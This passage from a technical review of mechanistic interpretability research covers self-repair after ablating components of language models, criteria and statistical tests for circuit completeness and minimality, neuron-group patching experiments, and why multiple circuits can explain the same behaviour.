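To measure what a later component contributes at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues held the core neurons at that dose and recorded the margin. They then replaced the later component's activation with its value on the partner statement, computed with the core at the same dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. They call this contribution E and propose that it follows a straight line:

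E = own + γλ

Here "own" is the contribution that doesn't depend on the core, and γ measures how strongly the component responds to the core's signal. The proportional component in the table has an own contribution of −0.2 and a γ of −0.6. Components with a negative γ are "counterweights", whose contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. Components with a positive γ are "relays", which pass the signal on and contribute less when it weakens.

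The changes could be large. On true statements, one neuron in Gemma lowered the margin by 1.42 in the ordinary run but raised it by 0.47 when the core was set to its partner's value.

### How far the straight line goes

The researchers chose the later components in advance from the models' weights, keeping neurons and directions that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. They report that 68 of the 81 components the core could affect follow the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. The ratio of counterweights to relays is weak evidence about models in general, since other ways of choosing components could give a different one.

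The figure of 68 also shows only how many components respond to the core. A component was counted if its slope was reliably different from zero, whether or not a straight line fitted its responses closely. Ahmad and colleagues tested the straight-line fit separately. They fitted each line to doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance in these new measurements, depending on the model.

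A gentle curve fit better than a straight line, as did joining the nearest measured points, which cut the total error to about a quarter. The claim is therefore only that the response is smooth and that a line is a good first approximation. The smoothness is still evidence against a sharp threshold in most of these components. For doses beyond −1, which push the core past the partner's value, the responses level off and most of the lines no longer fit.

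A component with a negative slope can still raise the margin in the ordinary run. For example, if its own contribution is 1 and γ is −0.3, it adds 0.7 at a dose of 1 and 1.3 at a dose of −1. It supports the answer throughout this range, and more strongly as the core weakens, so some would call it a backup. The law describes how a component responds, but we can't determine from the law alone which row of the first table the component belongs to.

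Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, treating name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Seven of the ten later heads they examined had reliable slopes, all negative. Five of the seven were backup name movers, while two other backup heads had no reliable slope. The strongest response came from the copy-suppression head 10.7, which had a slope of −0.89. The next largest was −0.13.

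The paper acknowledges that its results don't rule out a component that has almost no link to the core in the ordinary run and becomes active only after an ablation. The main task covers one kind of judgement at one token position, so it would be much too strong to conclude that self-repair is always the release of existing opposition.

### The disagreement about normalisation

Rushing and Nanda attribute a substantial share of self-repair to normalisation, while Ahmad and colleagues think it can't explain their results. In three of the four models, Ahmad and colleagues measured how the final normalisation scale changed and calculated how much of the change in one strongly responding neuron's contribution this could explain. The most it could explain was 4.5%, and in half of the cases rescaling would have moved the contribution in the wrong direction. Rescaling multiplies a contribution by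 a positive factor, so it also can't explain why the Gemma neuron's contribution changed from negative to positive.

The two results are compatible because the interventions differed. Rushing and Nanda removed a head's output, which tends to shorten the residual stream vector. Ahmad and colleagues swapped one natural activation for another and sometimes pushed it further, which can leave the vector's length unchanged or increase it. They acknowledge that normalisation does have an effect when researchers delete a component, and that such experiments need to control for it. The output measures also differed, and a change of scale affects a single large logit more than it affects a margin.

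Rushing and Nanda's normalisation result therefore still applies to an ordinary ablation. They also suggest one way to control for this effect, which is to keep S at its original value.

### Cutting a single path

Gupta and colleagues studied compensation for a practical reason. Compressing a language model damages its components, and they wanted to know how much of that damage reaches the output. They divided the response to damaged retrieval heads into separate parts:

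H = D − R − B − N

D is the direct contribution lost from the ablated heads, and H is the fall in the margin. R is the release of copy suppression, B is the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and N is the effect of the final normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, ablating the ten most important retrieval heads produced a total repair of 0.97. The release of copy suppression accounted for 0.32 of this and the other heads and MLP layers for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for the final normalisation.

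An experiment on the Pythia models bears on the claim that all compensation is released opposition. It removed the retrieval heads' output from the inputs of selected later heads, while every other component still received it. If a later head responds to ablation because it reads the retrieval heads directly, it should react to this cut much as it does to a full ablation.

The copy-suppression heads responded by contributing more to the margin. The backup heads contributed more after a full ablation, but after the cut their contribution hardly changed or fell slightly. They therefore appear to respond to wider changes that the ablation causes in other components, not just to losing the retrieval heads' output as an input.

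This fits Ahmad and colleagues' account for copy suppression but makes it less convincing for backup heads. It doesn't refute the straight line, because their slopes include every path from the core to the later component, and a backup head could respond in proportion to the dose through several intermediate steps. Head 11.10 in GPT-2 small also seems to have been influenced indirectly. Its response was curved until Ahmad and colleagues also fixed head 10.7, and then became nearly straight, which suggests that 11.10 had been receiving much of the core's influence through 10.7.

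Some evidence from GPT-2 small supports direct reading. Ahmad and colleagues calculated from the weights how well the name movers' output matches what each later head uses in its queries. Across the ten heads, this match had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the strength of the response. But ten heads are a small sample, and a correlation with the weights is weaker evidence than cutting the path. Backup heads may also work differently in GPT-2 small and Pythia.

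Neither study varied the amount of damage while cutting individual paths. Doing both could show whether backup heads change gradually along an indirect path or switch on once the damage reaches a certain level.

### Less repair in larger models

Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, which all had the same training data in the same order. To make the damage comparable, they adjusted the ablations so that the retrieval heads lost a direct contribution of about 0.8 in each model. Three of the models responded like this on new prompts:

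| Response to the ablation | 410 million | 1 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution lost | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Release of copy suppression | 0.58 | −0.05 | 0.08 |
| Net change in other heads | 0.17 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Net change in MLP layers | −0.01 | −0.09 | 0.07 |
| Normalisation | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Fall in the margin | −0.07 | −0.23 | 0.58 |

The two smaller models ended with a slightly higher margin than before the ablation. In the smallest, the compensation came mainly from the release of copy suppression, while in the next one it came entirely from other heads. The largest model made up less than a third of the loss. An answer that stays the same after ablation in a small model may therefore change after the same loss in a larger one, even on the same task.

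The largest model's backup heads may have been active even though the net change was small. The researchers selected 34 heads that had responded positively on a separate set of prompts and held them at their ordinary outputs during the ablation. This lowered the margin by a further 0.30, although the net change in all the other heads had been only 0.07. Some heads may have compensated while others made the damage worse, and holding the compensating heads fixed also affects later components.

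The same contrast appeared when the researchers damaged the retrieval heads without removing them, by reducing the precision of their weights to four bits (at most 16 values per weight). The share of the lost contribution that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the largest, though not steadily. In OPT, another family of models, it rose from 41% to 98%.

Size is unlikely to be the only factor in how much a model compensates. McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers from a model with 7 billion parameters and found about 70% compensation on factual prompts. The Pythia model of nearly the same size made up only about 32% of the loss in the ablation experiment, which removed selected heads on the indirect-object task. Because the methods and tasks differed, the figures are weak evidence of which model is more robust in general.

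### Why self-repair exists

Robustness to ablation has no obvious use, because a language model never loses a component in normal operation. McGrath and colleagues suggest that it might help during training. If a weight update occasionally breaks a component, the performance of a network that can compensate would drop less. They call this "natural dropout" and describe it as a conjecture. Supporting it would require evidence that components do fail during training and that self-repair grows in response.

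A second explanation for self-repair, which Rushing and Nanda call the iterative inference hypothesis, is that each layer refines a provisional prediction of the next token in the residual stream, reducing the remaining error. If an early head doesn't correct the error, a later one can. Self-repair would then result from how the model normally builds its answer.

The behaviour of the backup name movers supports this idea, and so does an experiment in which Rushing and Nanda added a head's own output to its input. One head in GPT-2 medium then contributed less to the correct logit, and its contribution fell further as they added more. The head appears to contribute less when its output is already in the residual stream. Other heads, however, contributed more.

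The iterative inference hypothesis also fits some computations badly. In the indirect-object circuit, the name movers depend on information from earlier heads, so not every head produces its own estimate of the final answer. Rushing and Nanda report, from informal observation, that self-repair seems absent for some heads with very common functions, such as attending to the previous token. Iterative inference would explain, at most, why certain heads have substitutes.

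Existing opposition needs a different explanation, since a component that lowers the right answer's logit looks harmful. Wang and colleagues speculate that the opposition prevents overconfident predictions, because training heavily penalises confident mistakes. Ahmad and colleagues found the same kinds of response in their four models before they were trained to follow instructions, so the opposition arises during the original training on text, although later training strengthened it in some cases.

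Gupta and colleagues propose that copy suppression corrects an overshoot. They calculated the margin each Pythia model would have if it stopped after each layer. In the four smaller models, the average margin rose above its final value and then fell. In the two largest, it was highest at the end, and these models had less copy suppression to release. The difference might arise because small models raise the right name too far and then correct it, while large models get closer the first time.

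Across training checkpoints in four of the models, overshoot and suppression broadly developed together. This fits the proposal, but the researchers didn't change either one during training to see whether the other followed. The overshoot also depends on what the right name is compared with. When the researchers compared it with the average of all other tokens instead of with the other name, the average score was highest at the final layer in all six models.

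## Testing groups of components for necessity

GPT-2 small can still do the indirect-object task after losing any single MLP layer except the first. In early experiments, however, Wang and colleagues found that it can't do the task after losing all the MLP layers beyond the first. A researcher who tested these eleven layers one at a time would conclude that none is necessary, although the model needs some of them.

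Researchers have to remove components in groups to find this kind of dependence. Each component can be either removed or kept, so n components have 2^n possible combinations. Twelve neurons have 4,096, the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit have about 67 million, and all 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10^43. The 26 heads form only 325 pairs, but testing just pairs would miss cases where any one of three components is enough to produce the answer.

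Removing a larger group isn't always a stricter test. Suppose component A adds 3 to the margin, B subtracts 2, and everything else adds 1, for a margin of 2. Removing A alone lowers the margin to −1 and changes the answer, but removing both A and B leaves a margin of 1, so the answer stays correct. So when a joint ablation leaves the answer unchanged, one member of the group may still be necessary on its own.

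Researchers can also learn little from a joint ablation that changes the answer, because any model fails if they remove enough of it. They therefore look for small groups and check whether every member matters.

### Completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues turned these requirements into two criteria for a circuit. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, K any set of components in C, and C \ K the circuit without K. F is the average margin when only the stated components run normally and all others are set to their average activations.

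A circuit is faithful if F(C) is close to F(M). It is complete if, for every K ⊆ C,

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small

In words, the circuit and the model should respond in the same way when they lose the same components. A circuit is minimal if, for every component v in C, there is some K ⊆ C \ {v} for which

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large

Suppose a model runs two identical circuits, C1 and C2, in parallel. The margin is 4 if at least one of them works and 0 if neither does. C1 alone is perfectly faithful, with a margin of 4, but it isn't complete. If we remove a set K containing all of C1 from both the circuit and the model, the circuit is empty and its margin is 0, while the model still has C2 and a margin of 4.

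The two circuits together are complete, and they are also minimal if every component of each circuit is essential to that circuit. Removing a component v of C1 has no effect while C2 works, but if C2 is removed first, as the set K, removing v reduces the margin from 4 to 0. A component therefore passes the minimality test if it matters after some other set, chosen by the researcher, has been removed. It can pass even if the intact model never needs it, as a backup head does when the name movers are removed first.

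All the heads in the indirect-object circuit passed the test, but some only narrowly. For most heads, Wang and colleagues chose K from other heads with the same role. Every head then changed the margin by at least 1% of its original value, which is only about 0.04.

Completeness was harder to establish. Wang and colleagues could not test every K, so they sampled in three ways. They removed random sets of heads, then whole classes of heads with the same role, and in both cases the circuit and the model responded similarly. Finally, they built sets one head at a time, choosing each head to maximize the mismatch. For the resulting sets, the two margins differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original margin. Most of these sets mixed heads with different roles and had no obvious interpretation.

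The same tests show why faithfulness isn't enough. By that measure, a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that oppose the right name looks slightly better than the 26-head circuit. It came within 0.1 of the full model's margin, while the 26-head circuit was 0.46 away. But when Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole classes of heads from both the model and the simpler circuit, the model did much better because it had replacements that the circuit lacked. The third kind of search found large mismatches for both circuits.

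### Statistical tests of published circuits

A search for the worst K can show that a circuit is incomplete, but finding nothing doesn't show that it is complete. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed tests that don't require a search through subsets. Three of them check whether a circuit has the properties of an ideal one:

- Equivalence: across inputs, the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often.
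- Independence: once the circuit is missing, the score of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's score.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. For comparison, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of its new connections and measure the change.

They applied these tests to six circuits from earlier research. Two were synthetic, written directly into the model's weights. The other four came from trained models and covered completing repeated sequences (induction), the indirect-object task, completing descriptions in program code (docstrings), and a "greater-than" task, in which a model reads "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" and should continue with a later year.

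| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both synthetic circuits | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Induction | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Docstrings | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Indirect object | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Greater-than | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The independence test comes closest to showing whether the whole circuit is necessary. For three of the four circuits from trained models, the rest of the network still contained information relevant to the task after the circuit was removed.

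A pass is harder to interpret. The test assumes independence and rejects it only if the data show a clear relationship, so it can miss a weak one in a small sample. Independence also doesn't guarantee that the rest of the network fails at the task. If the rest of the network had a margin of 2 on every input, its score would be independent of the full model's, but it would always prefer the right answer.

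The minimality test also differs from Wang and colleagues' criterion in that it removes one connection and leaves the rest of the circuit in place. In the example with two parallel circuits, it would label every connection unnecessary, since the other circuit would still produce the answer. This may partly explain why the indirect-object circuit failed the test. Its backup heads do little while the name movers work, so removing a connection to one of them should barely affect the output.

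Shi and colleagues also compared the circuits with random ones, which is an easier standard. They concluded that the four circuits were far from random parts of the network, although none was ideal. In two of the circuits, they could remove 20% of the connections with little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Removing a component and restoring one reveal different kinds of dependence. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use this difference to identify redundancy without testing every subset. They describe a circuit as a combination of three kinds of gate, each with several "senders" that feed a "receiver". For two senders, the gates work as follows:

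| Gate | Corrupt one sender in a clean run | Restore one sender in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| AND: the receiver needs both senders | The effect disappears | Nothing returns |
| OR: either sender is enough | Nothing changes | The full effect returns |
| ADDER: the senders' contributions add up | Part of the effect disappears | Part of the effect returns |

These are the joint, saturated and separate models from the earlier example with a margin of 4. The example's backup model doesn't fit any single gate, because one of its components also controls whether the other contributes.

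Corrupting components in a clean run (noising) finds every connection in AND and ADDER gates but can miss those in OR gates. Restoring components in a corrupted run (denoising) finds every connection in OR and ADDER gates but can miss those in AND gates. Chen and colleagues therefore run both searches. They assign a connection to an AND gate if only noising finds it, an OR gate if only denoising finds it, and an ADDER gate if both do.

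Noising can miss one or both senders in an OR gate, depending on the search method. Some methods estimate each connection's importance while all the others are in place, so neither sender appears to matter and both are missed. A greedy search tests the connections in turn and discards those with little effect. Once it discards the first sender, the second becomes essential and stays in the circuit. The resulting circuit is faithful, but it leaves out a mechanism that could have produced the same answer.

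According to Chen and colleagues, the smallest circuit that is as faithful as possible contains every connection in the AND and ADDER gates, but only one from each OR gate. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they define completeness by how far the model's behaviour changes when the whole circuit is removed. By this definition, the smallest circuit that is as complete as possible contains every connection in the OR and ADDER gates, but only one from each AND gate. The smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour can therefore differ from the smallest circuit whose removal destroys it.

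In their experiments on language models, OR gates typically connected several backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often connected paths with different functions, all of which were needed.

The method adds little computation to an existing search, but it assumes the gates are clearly distinct. Suppose two components each add 5 to the margin alone and 6 together. Removing one lowers their contribution by 1, so the pair falls between an OR gate and an ADDER gate. How a researcher classifies the pair depends on the smallest change they count as an effect. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that mismatched cut-offs in the noising and denoising searches make some ADDER connections look like AND or OR connections.

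### The Lion King neurons

A riddle about *The Lion King* shows how many questions can remain after a successful group removal. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. It argues that most neurons in modern language models have one main meaning and that researchers can study them directly. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

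Yavuz describes one of the essay's examples, in which Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about the Pride Lands with "Scar". Goodfire found 18 "Lion King" neurons in an attribution graph for the riddle. After it removed them, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers instead left the probability of "Scar" at 0.91.

To solve the riddle, the model has to identify Simba as the main character and then name his father's killer. Without the 18 neurons, it gives the answer to the first step, Simba.

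The random control makes it unlikely that removing just any 18 neurons from those layers would have had the same effect, so the experiment shows that the group as a whole mattered for this answer. It doesn't show that all 18 neurons were needed, or rule out that removing a different group would have had the same effect. Yavuz notes that the essay doesn't explain how Goodfire chose the group's size or what values replaced the neurons' activations.

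Knowing what each neuron usually responds to may not be enough to predict what a group of neurons does. In Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that a neuron could play a different role when another neuron is also active.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

Yavuz looked for similar effects in three smaller models: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The study is a small, single-author preprint and did not test Goodfire's neurons, but a group of 12 neurons is small enough to test completely.

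Yavuz started with 20 two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" and "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located?" Each has an intermediate answer (Simba, France) and a final one (Scar, Paris). Yavuz kept only the questions that the model answered correctly with a margin of at least 1, where the margin is the logit of the final answer minus that of the intermediate one. This left 10 or 11 questions per model.

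For each question, the experiment had three steps:

1. Run the model on the first step alone, for example "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", and store the neurons' activations at the last token.
2. Choose 12 neurons whose stored activations are expected to lower the margin most when copied into the full question. Half are the strongest when tested alone, and the rest come from a ranking based on gradients.
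3. Copy the stored activations into the full question for every subset of the 12 neurons, and measure the margin each time.

Copying all 12 activations usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, while copying those of 12 random neurons never did. When the models wrote out their answers, Qwen began with the intermediate answer on 9 of 11 questions, Llama on 9 of 11 and Gemma on 8 of 10.

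| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons flipped the preference | Smallest subset that flipped it, range and median | Questions with two flipping subsets that share no neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6, median 4 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8, median 2 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7, median 2 | 7 of 8 |

Patching the full group flipped the preference on 28 questions, but a smaller subset was always enough, and on 8 of those questions a single neuron was. On the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that flipped the preference had 4 neurons in Qwen, 8 in Llama and 7 in Gemma. The effect grew gradually as Yavuz patched more neurons.

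A flipping subset is minimal if no smaller subset within it also flips the answer. Yavuz first checked this by leaving one neuron out of the subset at a time, then corrected the method to check every smaller subset. The correction matters because some neurons may push the margin the other way, so leaving out one neuron might restore the original answer while leaving out two changes it again.

The subsets that share no neuron show that there are several ways to change the answer, but not that the model has several ways to reach it. Suppose the margin is 2 and patching each of six neurons lowers it by 1. Patching any three lowers the margin to −1, so two separate groups of three can each flip the answer. By the test for necessity, both groups are necessary for the right answer, given these replacement values. If the model instead had two parallel routes to "Scar", patching either route alone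 would leave the answer unchanged.

This also suggests why separate subsets were more common when the model was less confident. They were found for 13 of 15 questions with an original margin below 4, compared with 4 of 13 questions with a larger margin. If the neurons' effects simply add up, two separate subsets that each flip the answer must together lower the margin by more than twice its original size, which is easier when the margin is small.

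The effects were close to additive, although subsets generally had a somewhat smaller effect than the sum of their neurons' individual effects. The link with confidence is exploratory, because Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing results from Qwen. The questions with small margins may also differ from the others in other ways.

The method for choosing neurons also limits the results. It favours neurons that matter individually, so it could miss two neurons that matter only together. It could also miss a redundant pair, since neither neuron has much effect while the other is active. Yavuz found only 22 strong interactions among 2,112 pairs of neurons across the three models, but choosing the neurons differently might have revealed more.

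The evidence for the subsets that share no neuron also comes only from the margin. Yavuz had Qwen write out its answer to the *Lion King* question for four flipping subsets of four neurons each. Qwen answered "Simba" each time, but the four subsets had two neurons in common.

### When the usual controls aren't enough

Comparing a group of neurons with random neurons can show that the group is unusual without showing what it contributes. For example, Yavuz used two-option questions about capital cities, with options such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm", to find 12 nearly constant neurons in Qwen3-0.6B. These neurons matter under zero ablation but hardly at all under resampling.

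The group had passed several checks that might seem convincing:

- Zeroing it did far more damage than zeroing 12 random neurons, which had almost no effect.
- The neurons' individual effects added up almost perfectly.
- The ranking of the subsets' effects stayed nearly the same when Yavuz rephrased the questions.
- Zeroing the group lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions that had played no part in choosing the neurons.

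A single neuron in layer 14 had the largest effect on all ten original questions, even when Yavuz swapped the options. If the group stored facts about particular capitals, the same neuron would probably not matter most for every country. Yavuz found no evidence that the group carried question-specific information.

The 12 neurons weren't necessary for the answer either. None of their 4,096 subsets lowered the margin by even half when zeroed.

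The neurons in the two-step questions, by contrast, had a much weaker effect on other questions than on their own, lowering the margin by a median of 9% to 18% rather than 152% to 189%. But when Yavuz replaced their activations with those from an unrelated two-step question, the margin still fell by a median of 85% to 92%. Much of the effect may therefore come from disrupting the final answer, whatever the replacement contains. Yavuz recommends that studies of neuron groups report the original margin, the sizes of the subsets that change the answer, and a control that uses activations from other inputs.

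### Training a model to have small circuits

All these experiments tested groups of components in dense models, where each neuron has thousands of connections and a circuit can be hard to separate from the rest of the model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections.

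For simple tasks, such as choosing the quotation mark that closes a string, researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with everything outside it fixed at its average activation. When they instead ablated only the circuit and left the rest of the model intact, performance fell sharply.

The second test matters because a search for the smallest sufficient circuit would discard one of two parallel routes. If a complete second route had remained outside the circuit, the model should have kept its performance when the circuit was removed. Necessity is therefore easier to show in these models, at least for the circuit as a whole and when its activations are replaced with their averages.

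A weight-sparse model needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping larger models interpretable.

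## Different circuits that explain one behaviour equally well

Two searches of the same model can return different circuits for the same behaviour. The model may have several mechanisms that act together or operate on different inputs. Or it may have a single mechanism, and several partial descriptions of it pass the same tests.

Suppose three heads copy "Mary" in every indirect-object sentence. Each adds 2 to the margin in favour of "Mary" and the rest of the model subtracts 3, so the margin is 3. Any two of the heads keep it positive, so a search for the smallest sufficient circuit could return any of the three pairs. These three circuits describe one mechanism, because all three heads do the same thing in every sentence. A model that sometimes copies an answer from the text and sometimes recalls it from training has two mechanisms. We can't distinguish these cases by comparing lists of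 components.

### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests in mechanistic interpretability rule out all but one explanation. They used networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. Their first example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A full explanation has to state which part of the network computes XOR and which simpler logic gates that part uses as intermediate steps.

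The researchers ran every possible circuit with everything else removed and found 85 that were perfectly accurate. For each of these 85 circuits, they then listed every way to label its neurons as logic gates without contradicting the activations. The circuits had 535.8 such labellings on average, or 45,543 in total.

One neuron can have several valid labels because its activations don't determine which values count as 0 and which as 1. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if we count activations above 0.5 as 1, and AND if we count only those above 1.5.

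Méloux and colleagues then reversed the order, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for each in the network. To pass, an algorithm's intermediate values had to match particular activations, so that changing a value in the algorithm always had the same effect on the output as swapping the matching activation in the network. Both algorithms passed, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network.

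As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. The true numbers are higher, because the researchers skipped the densest circuits to keep the search manageable.

Networks trained on several gates at once had fewer explanations for each gate. The number declined clearly up to four gates, with no clear change after that. Language models learn a vast number of tasks, so the growth in explanations with network size may overstate the problem for them.

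Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. The network may have used fewer strategies than that, because circuits count as different even if they differ by only one connection, and explanations count as incompatible even if they only place the same algorithm in different neurons.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

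One reply is that an explanation only has to be useful. If it lets researchers predict and control a model's behaviour, it may not matter that another explanation would work equally well. Méloux and colleagues note that Wu and colleagues used this argument to defend a search method in the dispute about misleading directions.

This is a good reply for questions on which the rival explanations agree. But two circuits that reproduce the same outputs can give different predictions about what will happen when a particular head is removed. They can also give different predictions for new inputs, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out. A researcher who wants to disable a behaviour by removing part of a model therefore needs more than a circuit that reproduces the behaviour.

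In their experiments, Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation, another suggested way to choose, still left more than one candidate. They also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

Some non-uniqueness is harmless, because a coarse explanation and a detailed one can both be true. For example, "the model copies a name" is compatible with a list of the heads that copy it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that interpretations can't be unique because each depends on a chosen level of detail. At one extreme, a circuit is a perfect but useless interpretation of itself. However, differences in level of detail can't explain the XOR results, because Méloux and colleagues fixed the level in advance.

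The *Dead Salmons* paper distinguishes two reasons why different circuits can explain one behaviour equally well. The first is underspecification, where the observations are too weak to decide between explanations. Restricting which explanations are allowed can help. The second is overdetermination, where the network itself has several pathways that are each sufficient to produce the behaviour. Researchers then need more targeted interventions to separate the pathways.

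The paper takes its name from a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to emotional photographs in a dead salmon. Some interpretability methods, including circuit discovery, have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network. If the analysis finds an equally convincing circuit in that copy, the original result is little evidence of what the trained model learned.

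### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

Yavuz, who found separate sets of neurons that could each flip an answer, cites a larger-scale search for separate circuits in a pretrained language model. In that study, *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that do the indirect-object task with every other connection set to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

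The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96 of them. Each ranked the right name above the wrong one in every test sentence. When the researchers ran 20 such searches, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy, but of the 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all of them.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has many mechanisms for the task and that these are active during normal operation. Their own removal test makes this doubtful. When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names, even though 93% of the second circuit's connections remained. If the second circuit were an independent route, the model should have had a good chance of still getting the answer. Perhaps the 96 connections the circuits share are essential, or the second circuit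 works only when the rest of the network is inactive. Either would mean that the model doesn't have the two separate routes the circuits suggest.

The study's smallest circuit shows that testing a circuit in isolation can be misleading. Its three connections run from the input to the first MLP layer, then to head 10.7, then to the output. On its own, this circuit chose the right name 86.7% of the time, even though 10.7 is the copy-suppression head, which normally works against the right name.

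The head probably attends equally to every word when nothing reaches its queries and keys. It would then suppress each name in proportion to how often it occurs. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head would suppress "John" more, leaving "Mary" as the answer. If this is right, the three-connection circuit solves the task by a method the intact model doesn't use.

Chen and colleagues also cut these connections in the full model:

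| Connections cut | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Cutting any one of the three connections breaks the chain but hardly changes accuracy, so the model can't be relying on the chain. Cutting a second connection does much more damage, which must come from breaking other paths that use the same connections.

When the researchers removed all three connections from their existing circuits, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. They then searched again with the three connections banned and found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. But when they ran a separate search for each order of the names in the sentence, they again found small circuits that worked without the three connections. A set of connections can therefore look essential because researchers have combined two kinds of input.

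The researchers also give a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. Suppose each connection adds a fixed amount to the margin. Choosing 10 connections out of 40 gives about 848 million possible circuits. If their margins all lie between −5 and 5 and we round them to two decimal places, there are only 1,001 possible values, so on average more than 800,000 circuits share each one. Many circuits with few connections in common will therefore have nearly the same output. This supports the claim that many descriptions pass the same test, but it doesn't show that the model has many mechanisms, because the argument would work for any large sum of small contributions.

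A stricter test can reduce the number of circuits that pass. With another search method, the two least similar circuits overlapped by 6% when circuits only had to get the task right, and by 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. Overlap here is the number of connections the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either one.

### Circuits for common and rare words

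*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different circuits mean different mechanisms by changing the words in a task while keeping the task the same. The model sees five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five again, and should continue with the target. Meaning doesn't help it predict the target, so it has to find the earlier sequence and copy the word that followed it.

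The researchers divided words into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training data, from low to very high frequency. Within each band, the most common words were only about 3.5 times as frequent as the rarest. The bands had the same mix of word lengths, and each prompt used words from one band. A fifth set of prompts served as the control and drew on all four bands in proportion to the words' frequency.

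They searched for circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. To find each circuit, they removed connections one at a time, replacing each one's signal with the signal from a prompt without the repetition, and left out of the circuit those whose removal barely changed the output. They ran this search three times for each model under each of five conditions, with new words and prompts each time, which gave 75 circuits.

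At first, the results seemed to show that the models handle rare and common words differently. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were bigger, and circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, circuits found with the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the two more common bands, while circuits found with the more common bands were only 71.7% accurate on the rarer ones.

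But the circuits mostly worked across bands. In the largest model, they averaged 88% accuracy on the condition they came from and 86% on the others. The gap was 2 or 3 percentage points in every model. The transfer was lopsided because the larger circuits contain most of the connections in the smaller ones.

The connections found in all five conditions were not enough to match the full circuit's accuracy, especially in the largest model, where they achieved only 14% of it. Adding those found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in every model above 70 million parameters. Requiring a connection to appear in all five conditions therefore leaves out some of the shared mechanism, probably because some connections are interchangeable and the search doesn't always select the same ones.

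Bayat Makou and colleagues also added "band-specific" connections to the strict core. The gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the connections' own band. These figures may overstate the evidence for a common mechanism, because the added sets may have included connections that other bands share. The paper describes the added connections as unique to one band, but in every model the gain equals the whole difference between the core and the full circuit. The tests of complete circuits don't have this problem.

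A small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points remained for a circuit's own band. It disappeared when the researchers replaced the missing signals with zeros, although accuracy in the three largest models was then too low for a useful comparison. Any difference between the bands' mechanisms is therefore small, at least at the level of connections between whole heads and MLP layers. Two bands could still use the same connection at different token positions or to carry different features.

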